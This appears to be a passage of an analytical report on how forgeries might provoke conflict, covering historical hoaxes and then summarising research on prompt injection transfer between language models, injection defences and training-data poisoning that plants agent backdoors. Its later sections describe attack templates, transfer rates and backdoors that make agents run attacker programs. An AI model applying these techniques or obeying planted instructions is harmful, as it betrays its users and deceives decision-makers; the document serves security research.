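Gunmen attacked Mumbai on 26 November 2008, and 171 people died. India blamed Pakistani militants. Late on 28 November, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story about a week later, reported that the caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory words and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted against the people behind the attack.

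Pakistan's procedure for such calls required staff to take down the number and message, consult the foreign ministry, involve the high commission and ring back. Because of the tension, senior members of the president's staff skipped all of this and put the call through.

Many people in the presidency concluded that India was preparing for war. The prime minister hurried back from Lahore, and a special plane went to Delhi to collect the foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi. Fighter jets patrolled with live ammunition, and the air force spent about a day on its highest alert. A top security official spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border. Most of these were temporary precautions of the kind Kahn thought a commander could take on an ambiguous warning. One official told Dawn that war might not have been imminent, "but it was not possible to take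 any chances".

Officials in Islamabad also telephoned Washington, which ended the scare. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, rang the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night. He told her that his only conversation had been a cordial one with Qureshi on the Friday. Qureshi confirmed this at a news conference the next day, so Pakistan had the denial from one of its own ministers as well as from India. By late Saturday evening the alarm had subsided.

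Indian officials at first gave conflicting accounts of the call. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* draws on leaked American cables in which the ambassador to India, David Mulford, reported that an Indian foreign ministry official told his embassy on 1 December that Mukherjee had phoned Zardari. India's national security adviser contradicted her that day, and she withdrew the claim two days later. Mulford suspected that she had misinterpreted talking points Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari called. If she had made the same mistake on the night of the alert, Washington would have had official Indian confirmation of a call that never took place.

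For a while, India and Pakistan disagreed about who had made the call. The caller ID had shown a Delhi number, and some Pakistani officials were convinced that the caller worked in the Indian foreign ministry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) quotes Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, as insisting that the call came from a "verified official phone number" of that ministry. Mukherjee responded by accusing Pakistan of leaking the story, according to The Financial Express' *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (2008).

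A year after the calls, unnamed investigators gave a different explanation in Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war*. They said the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a Pakistani militant in prison over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, using a secret mobile phone with a British SIM card. By their account, he first rang Mukherjee's office and said he was Zardari. The operator began a check and told him the minister would call back. Sheikh then rang Zardari, and after him Pakistan's army chief, Ashfaq Parvez Kayani. He also tried to reach Rice, but American security checks stopped him.

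This makes the episode an attack on both sides, or at least an attempt at one. The investigators also offered an explanation for the Delhi number, concluding that the call from the Indian ministry was India's own attempt to verify the man who had rung it. If so, India's sensible precaution produced the evidence that persuaded Pakistani officials. The investigators also told Dawn that they had reached their findings within hours, and that intelligence agencies raided the jail on 29 November and then filed the matter as secret. Rehman's statement about the verified number came more than a week after that raid.

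The evidence that the call was a hoax is strong, since India, Qureshi and the American ambassador all reached that view. The evidence that Sheikh made it is weaker. Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Athar Abbas, did not believe that a hoaxer could have got through to the army chief. The Hindu places Sheikh in Karachi rather than Hyderabad, though a prison official told Dawn that he later had Sheikh moved to Karachi. It is also not known whether Sheikh acted alone or for Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group that India held responsible for the attack.

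### A fake article and a nuclear warning, 2016

Pakistan's government was also the target of the false story about Israel that Johnson cites. On 20 December 2016, a website called AWD News published a supposed threat by Israel's defence minister to destroy Pakistan if it sent troops into Syria, according to Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad*. AWD News attributed the words to Moshe Ya'alon, who had resigned in May, as Dunya News' *Khawaja Asif makes nuclear threat against Israel* points out, so anyone who looked up the name of Israel's defence minister would have seen the mistake.

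Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, evidently believed the reports. On 23 December he wrote on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry replied there the next day that the reports were "entirely false". Asif later deleted the post, according to NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences*, and the incident ended without escalating.

The deception influenced a minister but, as far as is known, did not lead to any movement of weapons. It was easy to correct because Israel and Pakistan were not in a crisis and neither wanted one. Pakistan would have been more suspicious of an Israeli denial during a confrontation.

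The Express Tribune's *Iranian fake news website provoked Khawaja Asif to threaten Israel* reports the view of Lee Foster, an analyst at the security company FireEye, that AWD News belonged to an Iranian influence operation the company had uncovered on Facebook. This is one company's judgment about who ran the site, and it does not establish that anyone wrote the article with Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, in mind. The site had a record of publishing conspiracy theories, and Asif may have just been the most senior person to believe one.

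### Forged remarks by Qatar's emir, 2017

Early on 24 May 2017, the Qatar News Agency's website published remarks that the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, had supposedly made at a military ceremony, calling Iran an "Islamic power" and praising Hamas. Al-Bab's *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'* cites numerous witnesses who confirmed that he attended the ceremony but gave no speech. Qatar's government says it sent out alerts within 45 minutes. Later that morning, the same remarks ran along the bottom of a genuine video of the ceremony on the agency's YouTube channel.

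Despite the alerts, Saudi government outlets went on broadcasting the remarks, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt banned Qatari media. On 5 June, after 12 days in which they could have checked whether the remarks were genuine, the four states cut diplomatic and trade ties with Qatar. They then presented 13 demands, including that Qatar close the broadcaster Al Jazeera.

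Investigators from the American FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency helped Qatar confirm that its news agency had been hacked. It is less clear who did it. In early June, CNN reported that American investigators blamed Russian hackers (reproduced in Snopes, 2017). In July, the Washington Post cited unnamed American intelligence officials who said that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the plan the day before the hack (reprinted in The Independent as *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*). Those officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or hired someone, so the two reports could both be true. The UAE denied involvement, and its minister Anwar Gargash called the Post's story untrue in a London speech (DW, *UAE denies Qatar media hack*, 2017).

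If the American officials were right, this was hardly a catalytic provocation, because the UAE was a party to the quarrel and would have been forging its own grounds for action. At least one of the governments that responded would then have known the remarks were false. *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), from Qatar's Government Communications Office, calls the remarks a pretext. That fits the history, since in 2013 the same neighbours had accused Qatar of harbouring dissidents and supporting the Muslim Brotherhood. The forgery probably affected the timing of the break more than its causes, and a prompt denial will not stop a government that finds the forgery useful.

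### Malware disguised as North Korean, 2018

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive program disabled thousands of computers belonging to the organisers and one of their technology suppliers. Wi-Fi and display screens failed, and visitors could not print their tickets. The program, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, contained traces of the Lazarus Group, a hacking team that works for North Korea.

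Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* recounts how security companies contradicted one another for several weeks. Intezer, an Israeli company, used its own software for comparing malicious programs and found links between Olympic Destroyer and Chinese groups. Recorded Future found similarities to North Korean code but declined to name a culprit. Microsoft announced that the program used a known exploit called EternalRomance, then withdrew the claim days later.

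Kaspersky's automated system made the most confident attribution. It examined the "Rich header", a record of the programming tools used to build a file, which can help identify who built it. The header exactly matched those of known Lazarus files and matched nothing else in Kaspersky's collection.

Some Kaspersky researchers doubted the match to North Korea's Lazarus group because other evidence did not fit. Kim Jong-un's sister was at the ceremony. The attackers had also protected part of the program with the password "123" and written it into the code, whereas Lazarus used long passwords and kept them out of its code. The researchers checked each feature by hand and found that the header did not match the code beneath it, because somebody had copied the Lazarus fingerprint onto a different program. Vitaly Kamluk, one of the researchers, told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible",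 even though his own team had just exposed the forgery, according to *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*, a Reuters report published by SBS. Risky Business' newsletter *Srsly Risky Biz* later judged that the North Korean disguise had lasted only a few days.

Unnamed American officials blamed Russian military spies within weeks, and in October 2020 a grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), alleges that the officers studied Lazarus programs for months so that they could imitate them and avoid identification. An indictment is not a verdict, but this one is detailed. It says the motive was the International Olympic Committee's decision to bar Russian athletes from competing under their own flag because of a state doping programme,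 and nothing in it suggests that the officers wanted the two Koreas to fight. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an essay in The National Interest, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky explain the choice of North Korea by its reputation, since its hacking of Sony Pictures had already made it a natural suspect.

This case comes closest to the problem of AI advisers, although no language model was involved. The forger targeted a feature that analysts' software was likely to weigh heavily, and the software returned a perfect match. In Baliga and colleagues' deterrence model, near-certain attribution gives a skilled forger this same opening. The companies' use of different tools may also have helped, because the tools erred in different directions and their disagreement was a reason to keep looking. If every analyst had relied on the same fingerprint, they might all have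 blamed North Korea.

### What interrupted the deceptions

In four of the cases, somebody exposed the falsehood long before anyone identified its author. Zardari's government learned within about a day that Mukherjee had not threatened it, but Sheikh's name did not become public for a year. Qatar disowned the remarks attributed to the emir within 45 minutes, and governments still dispute who planted them. Kaspersky proved that the Lazarus fingerprint was false but could not name the forger. A government that wants to avoid a war therefore needs at first to establish only that its rival did not do or say the thing in question, which is often easier than identifying the forger, particularly if it can ask the rival.

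Asking for confirmation worked when the answer came through a channel the forger did not control. Rice phoned Mukherjee herself, and Qureshi knew first-hand what Mukherjee had said to him. The weak confirmations either came from a single source, as with the three Soviet channels, or were themselves misleading, as with the Delhi number on the caller ID. If two AI advisers reached the same conclusion from the same planted web page, their agreement would also be weak confirmation, because it would rest on a single source.

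Time helped as well. Even in the hurried case of 2008, officials had a night and a day to make telephone calls. In 1967, more than three weeks passed between the false report and the Israeli attack, and Egypt made several deliberate decisions during that time. No leader in the five cases had only minutes to decide on a launch, which is the situation that worries Johnson most, so the cases can't show whether the same checks would work at that speed.

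The recipient's existing wishes or fears seem to have mattered more than the quality of the forgery. The AWD News article was crude, but it convinced a defence minister for at least a day. The Soviet report was more believable because Israeli officials had in fact made threats. The caller in 2008 used a script that anyone following the news could have written two days after the attack on Mumbai, and he succeeded because Zardari's staff already expected something like it. As the formal models would predict, a provoker who waits for the right moment can succeed with crude evidence.

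### One double-sided case in five

Only the 2008 calls were aimed at both rivals, and the evidence for that comes from unnamed investigators cited by Dawn. The deception worked on only one side, because an operator in Mukherjee's office followed instructions and Zardari's staff did not. Moscow misled Egypt and Syria, which were allies. The forged Israeli threat misled Pakistan, and the Olympic malware briefly misled analysts about who had attacked South Korea. The Qatari forgery gave several states on the same side of a dispute a reason to act. In none of these cases did a provoker convince two enemies at the same time that each was about to attack the other.

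The known cases are a poor guide to how often such attempts fail, because most became famous after an official was deceived. In 2008, the hoaxer who reached Zardari apparently also tried to call Mukherjee and Rice, but ordinary security checks stopped him both times. The public heard about those two attempts only because the call to Zardari got through. Foreign ministries and intelligence services presumably discard other hoaxes without telling the public, so a list of known cases makes governments look more gullible than they are.

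A bias in the other direction is harder to measure, because a forgery that nobody has exposed still appears in the histories as a genuine provocation by the state it imitated. The solved cases may therefore be the clumsier ones, in which the forgers made mistakes such as naming a minister who had left office or leaving a fingerprint that did not match the code.

All five cases also predate the easily made synthetic voices and videos available to a provoker today. A cloned voice might have made the man who called Zardari more convincing, but it would not have changed what happened when Rice called Mukherjee, provided she used a number the man had not supplied.

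## Experiments on inputs that mislead several models at once

Unless two governments' AI advisers make different mistakes, the governments can't count on them to disagree about a forgery, as security companies' tools did over the 2018 Olympic malware. Researchers can partly measure whether models make the same mistakes by taking an input that misleads one model and counting how many others it misleads. The models in these experiments were not advising governments, and most of the attackers tried to make a model take an action, such as sending an email, rather than accept a claim about a rival state.

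### How researchers measure transfer

Most of the experiments use indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. To measure transfer, a researcher takes an injection that worked on one model (the source) and runs it unchanged on another (the target). The success rate is the share of runs in which the target does what the attacker wanted.

The measured success rate depends heavily on which attacks the researcher counts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was the most resistant, with 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeding. When the organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 2.5 per cent succeeded against Opus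 4.5. An attack that worked once may also fail when repeated against the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, such repeats succeeded half the time or a little more, so a transfer rate of 50 per cent may be close to the best an attacker can expect.

Two models' errors appear correlated when attacks that beat one succeed against the other more often than attacks usually do. A high transfer rate alone does not show a common weakness, because a model that falls for 80 per cent of all attacks will also fall for about 80 per cent of those that beat another model when the two models' mistakes are unrelated.

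### Attacks in ordinary language

The competition tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of material the agent would read. In most of them, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks for a list of urgent emails, and a planted marketing message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its reply. Leaving one report out of an intelligence summary would be a similar failure.

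Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of successful attacks with almost the same wording. The largest had 63 submissions, all from one participant, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. No single text necessarily beat all nine, but one template needed only small changes to serve many purposes. Such a template would be useful to a provoker who needs two matching deceptions, each blaming a different state. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the major models share a weakness, perhaps because of the way developers train them to follow instructions.

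In the reruns, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, 44 to 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, though they worked 25 to 64 per cent of the time on weaker models. Forty-four attacks is a small sample. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may make attacks seem to transfer between models more often than they do.

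Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found the same pattern with a more controlled design. They planted persuasive text with a button or link in clones of six websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked. They ran the same 630 combinations of task and text on six models. GPT-5 clicked in 13 per cent of them and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 43 per cent. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

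Much of that difference comes from the models' different failure totals. Eighty combinations succeeded against GPT-5, 273 against DeepSeek-R1, and 71 against both. Those 71 make up 89 per cent of GPT-5's failures and 26 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's. The same overlaps are enough to calculate φ, the correlation between two models' failures.

| Pair of models | Both click, if failures were unrelated | Both click, in the experiment | φ |
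|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B | 3.4% | 10.3% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5% | 11.3% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick | 7.2% | 12.7% | 0.30 |

These pairs include the highest and lowest of all 15 values. The highest is for a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, two competing companies. The failures of GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI, coincide less. Part of the difference arises because φ cannot reach 1 when two models fail at different rates, but the OpenAI pair also scores lower as a share of the maximum φ possible for each pair (0.74 against 0.87).

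These models probably fail together because of the attacks rather than a shared ancestry. Planted buttons succeeded more than three times as often as planted links, and buttons account for 77 of the 80 attacks that succeeded against GPT-5. If some texts and pages make every model more likely to click, even unrelated models will tend to fail on the same inputs. A provoker could therefore find correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between advisers from separate developers, at least for inputs like these. The experiment is limited because Korgul and colleagues ran the full set once, on models from 2025, and counted a single click as success.

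Two other measurements of transfer are far lower. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft calculates in *CounterSteer* (2026) that only 14.3 per cent of attacks transferred between the models in LLMail-Inject, a challenge in which people tried to hijack AI email assistants. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attempts to extract forbidden payments against all 14 of its models. Only 83 worked on any model, 43 of those worked on exactly one, and none worked on more than five.

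The studies define a successful attack differently, which may explain much of the gap between their figures. In TRAP the agent only had to click, whereas the LLMail-Inject checker required the attacker's exact content to be sent, and in *APort Vault* a forbidden payment had to go through. *APort Vault* also reports that attacks carried over to other models far more readily when they only had to make the model request a payment. Attacks seem less likely to work on a second model when they require a more precise response. A provoker who only wants two advisers to lean towards blaming the rival needs less precision than someone stealing money, so the higher figures may be a better guide to his chances.

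### Inputs tuned to one model

An attacker can also automate the search for an input that works. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared two methods in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The first uses the target model's internal calculations to choose near-gibberish strings to put around an instruction, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. In the second, another language model writes plausible messages and improves them using only the target's replies.

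Hofer and colleagues tuned the gibberish on Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, and tested the resulting inputs on seven other models. They used only cases in which the input had already worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time. They tuned some inputs for one task and others, which they call universal, to work across many.

| Target model | Success of task-specific inputs | Success of universal inputs |
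|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

This is the clearest evidence that common descent can matter. Suppose both advisers resembled Qwen3-32B and a provoker had rehearsed on the small public model. At the universal rate, he would mislead both from 13 per cent of the time, if their failures were unrelated, to 36 per cent, if they always failed together. If one adviser were GPT-5, he would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time whatever the correlation, because he can't mislead both more often than he misleads the one that is harder to mislead.

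But the four models outside the Qwen family were also commercial systems, which may be harder to attack. Even when Hofer and colleagues developed plausible messages directly against GPT-5, the best kind worked only 4.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent on Qwen3-4B. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the steep drop in success outside the family comes from different ancestry and how much from better defences.

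Other 2026 results suggest that attacks can sometimes transfer between models without shared ancestry. For *Heads of Security* (2026), researchers trained attacker models against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, then ran fixed sets of 100 injections from them on models they had not trained against. The highest success rate was 91 per cent, on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The same attacker reached 75 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, and results on other targets varied widely. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a model trained to attack GPT-5.6-Terra also had a high success rate against GPT-6-Luna with no further training. An attacker that can be reused this way can write a new text for each victim, which suits a provoker who must tell each capital a different story.

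Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found in *AnchorRep* that tuned inputs transferred more between models with similar internal representations when the models came from the same family (a rank correlation of 0.91), but somewhat less when they came from different families (−0.34). They also found that training a model to move its representations away from another's cut the success of transferred attacks to 1.1 per cent or less on five models.

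### Why some attacks stay with one model

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how networks represent information. A neural network turns an input x into a list of numbers, its internal representation h(x), and calculates its answer from that list. In the paper's simplest case, the answer is w·h(x), where w is a set of weights. A second network can give the same answer to every input with a different representation, Q⁻¹h(x), and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix.

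If an attacker changes x, both networks' answers change by the same amount, because they compute the same function. If he could instead add δ directly to each network's representation, the first network's answer would change by w·δ and the other's by w·(Qδ). These are equal only if the two representations happen to be aligned. When Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the attack moves the other network's answer in the intended direction only half the time, and the average size of its effect is about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first network. With 4,096 dimensions, that is a little over 1 per cent.

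Gupta and colleagues then tested this on language models by adding learned numbers directly to a model's internal input. These attacks almost never carried over between independently developed models, but they did carry over, often at full strength, among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model fine-tuned on three datasets. The fine-tuned versions had nearly identical internal representations, with an average similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independent models.

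Two defence ministries that adapted the same public model would be in a similar position if their additional training was equally light. The result shows how alike their advisers would remain, but it doesn't give a provoker a way to attack them, because he can only plant text or pictures for a ministry's system to read and can't alter the numbers inside it.

Any text a provoker plants belongs to what Gupta and colleagues call the data space, where attacks can transfer between models but may not. Hofer and colleagues' gibberish text, for example, mostly failed on models from other developers. Transfer also seems to depend on how the attacker found the text. A search through one model's internal calculations can produce text that exploits quirks of that model, whereas a message that looks like an order from an administrator relies on habits that most models have learned. Neither study tested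 the case that matters most here, in which an attacker tunes a text on a public base model and then uses it on two systems that separate organisations have fine-tuned from that model.

### Pictures

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, with the same design and data but different random starting points. Slight pixel changes that fooled one classifier fooled the others about as often. Earlier research had already found that the same changes can fool more than one classifier.

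Two earlier teams failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. An image jailbreak is a picture altered so that a model produces material its developers trained it to refuse. The models that Gupta and colleagues studied use separate components to convert a picture into a form the language model can use, and each model converts it differently. A change to the pixels therefore acts more like a change to a model's internal representation than like a change to text. When the researchers attacked the representation after this conversion, their attacks transferred.

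More recent experiments have found much higher transfer. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) took web pages that had repeatedly compromised agents running on Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them on agents running on Google's Gemma-4-12B and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B. The pages worked 80 to 97 per cent of the time across all the defences tested. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) used words placed in a picture as the attack, and words tuned on one picture and question also worked on others. These results need not contradict Gupta and colleagues, because a model that reads text in pictures will read planted words however it converts the image, while the effect of faint changes to the pixels depends on the details of the conversion.

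A provoker could doctor a satellite picture in two ways. He could add faint noise to a genuine picture of an empty field so that a model reports mobile missile launchers, but noise that fools one vision-language model would probably not fool an unrelated one. Or he could paint in clearly visible launchers, as in Johnson's scenario of false satellite images. Any competent model or human analyst would then report them.

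### When common descent helps a provoker

A fabrication good enough to fool any reader can mislead two AI advisers even if their models are unrelated. The false report of 1967 reached Egypt in several versions and convinced human officials. If two AI advisers accepted a report like that, it would be because the report was plausible, and replacing one of them with an unrelated model would change little.

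Shared lineage between models matters most for inputs that people would see through or never notice. A page of gibberish, or a message saying that the reader is inside a simulation, would not persuade an intelligence officer, and he would not notice hidden text or faint pixel noise. Such inputs work only while officials rely on the AI adviser's summary. They also depend more on the particular model than inputs that would fool a person, so a provoker who uses them gains a lot if both capitals run closely related models.

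An official can expose a lineage-dependent input by looking at the original document or picture, which will contain nothing to support the adviser's claim. This check takes little effort and needs no contact with the rival. With a convincing forgery, looking at the original only reinforces the mistake, so the official needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the telephone call with which Condoleezza Rice ended the scare in 2008. Time pressure helps both kinds of deception, but it matters more for lineage-dependent inputs, because a few minutes with the source may be enough to expose them.

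### Obeying an instruction and believing a falsehood

Most of these experiments count hijacks, in which an agent drops its task and carries out the attacker's. Officials might notice a hijacked adviser because of its odd behavior. A corrupted assessment would be harder to spot, because the adviser would keep doing its job but reach the wrong conclusion. Several 2026 studies come closer to testing for corrupted assessments.

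*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models that produced compliance documents from material containing planted injections. Attacks that tried to override the model's instructions never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, but attacks that aimed to falsify the document succeeded in 45 per cent of trials. For GPT-4o, an older model, the figures were 30 and 100 per cent. Most kinds of attack succeeded against the three open models more than 83 per cent of the time. At rates this high, unrelated models will often fail on the same document by chance alone, so shared origins can add little to how often models fail together. The study used synthetic documents, which may be easier to corrupt than real files.

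*NameTrap* (2026) led coding agents to write a security flaw by giving variables in a program misleading names, without planting any instructions. Names generated by one model caused at least one such flaw with a different model in 171 of 261 pairings. In 68 of those pairings, the names worked better on the second model than on the one that generated them. Counting a single flaw as success is a low bar, but the result fits the idea that misleading content often works across unrelated models.

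Of these experiments, *Decision Hijacking* (2026) comes closest to testing an adviser's estimate. Its target, Jev, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of choices instead of writing a reply or using tools. Researchers gave Jev 510 cases containing attack text that others had written for ordinary agents. The plain text shifted Jev's probabilities more than a version that added a command to override the model's instructions. For an official who asks how likely a rival is to attack, the shifted probability is itself the harm, and it would directly change p in Baliga and Sjöström's conflict game.

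These tests concern compliance paperwork, computer code and general-purpose decisions, so their rates can't be used to estimate the chance that an AI adviser would misjudge a rival in a crisis. An intelligence adviser would compare a planted report with other reports, some of them secret, so a single document might influence it less. A planted report that fitted what the other reports suggested might influence it more.

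### Defences

Russinovich compared several defences on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, including his own, CounterSteer, which weakens the signal inside the model that makes retrieved text look like an instruction. PromptGuard-2 and PIGuard are separate programs that look for injections and filter them out, and spotlighting marks which text is untrustworthy. The adaptive attacker in the last column keeps rewriting its attack against the defended system.

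| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks still completed, relative to no defence | Success of an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% | 67.3% |
| Spotlighting | 42.0% | 92.5% | 58.5% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% | 52.7% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 17.5% |

PIGuard stops nearly every fixed attack, but the agent then fails at more than two-fifths of the work it could do before. Russinovich is assessing his own method, although he also reports where it fails. When the attacker searched for attacks that leave the agent using the right tool with the wrong details, such as a false account number, it succeeded against CounterSteer in 13 of 18 cases. It succeeded in only one against SecAlign, which retrains the model to ignore injected instructions.

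Replacing the model is a limited defence. *APort Vault* concludes that an organisation which switches models will probably escape a known attack but gain no general protection. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* reports less protection, since its attack pages usually still worked after a switch. Rival governments also choose their models separately. Each can avoid a popular public model, but may not know which model the other has built on.

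Dziemian and colleagues argue that better training will not be enough. They recommend systems that limit what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from steering its actions. An adviser built this way could read a planted web page without being made to delete a file or contact anyone. The page's claims could still enter the adviser's summary, because its job is to read such pages.

In Russinovich's banking tests, users tell an agent to pay a bill in a document, and the attack that still works is a false line on the bill. The line contains no instruction for a filter to detect, and the agent does exactly what its user asked. Russinovich concludes that models need controls that track where each value came from. In an AI adviser, such a control could show an official that a warning of imminent attack rests on one unverified web page, but not whether the page is true.

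## Experiments on poisoned training data and what related models inherit

A provoker who hides text in a web page must get both AI advisers to read that page during a crisis. He could also act months or years earlier by planting material in the models' training data. He might not have to plant anything, because developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on flaws along with skills.

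Data poisoning usually aims to create a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model acts normally the rest of the time, so routine tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the training text, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training itself and gives the victim the finished model. A provoker could try data poisoning by putting documents on the web, or model poisoning by publishing a doctored model for others to download.

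### How many documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an enormous amount of material for a large model. The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Half of the models read about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger ones among them read far more clean text. The other 36, all of the two smallest sizes, read either half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

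The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by how improbable each token of the output was, on a scale where a rise of 50 means the text has visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, yet the rise was about the same, so the effect depended on the number of documents, not their share. The same pattern appeared when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and again when they poisoned the later fine-tuning of two finished models while raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

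Gibberish would be useless to a provoker because any official would notice it. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and they state that they have not shown a complete attack. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened.

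The experiment was also limited in scale, as its largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model from the Latvian developer Tilde that was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 67 per parameter. Its developers say that models of similar size typically use at least twice as many. If the required number of poisoned documents really is constant, 250 would be enough for that model too, but this extrapolates to nearly eight times as much training text as the experiment tested, and to far more for the largest commercial models.

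### Backdoors that survive further training

Developers first train a model on web text (pretraining), then on selected conversations, human preferences and tasks with answers that a program can check (post-training). Outsiders can seldom tamper with post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive clean post-training. The team trained three models on 100 billion tokens of public web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison, and then turned each into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent did so at least once in 32 attempts.

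| Model size | Trigger is ordinary text | Trigger is a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training barely affected the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, the rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage of post-training and 92.7 per cent after the last. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on general tests (58.5 against 58.3 per cent at the largest size), and they ran the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples without the trigger.

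The ordinary text consisted of file paths in the user's own request that contained a company's name. The backdoor worked equally well on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. An attacker who uses a rare string instead still has to plant it where the agent will read it, because it would not appear there otherwise.

Counting the backdoor as successful if it works once in 32 attempts suits an attacker who can wait, but it makes the backdoor look more dependable than it is. If all prompts were equally susceptible, 92.7 per cent over 32 attempts would mean a success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt, though the true average could be higher if some prompts nearly always work. An adviser that raised the alarm in only one answer out of twelve might lead officials to investigate the inconsistency. A provoker who needs two governments to act in the same few days also has less time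 than a thief.

The number of documents was also much larger here, with a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent coming to about half a million. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 in a single run with the rare string, the backdoor worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20.0 per cent in the matching run at the full rate. In the other experiment, 250 documents were enough to produce gibberish. The two experiments differ in the behaviour planted, the trigger and the amount of later training, and neither shows which difference matters most.

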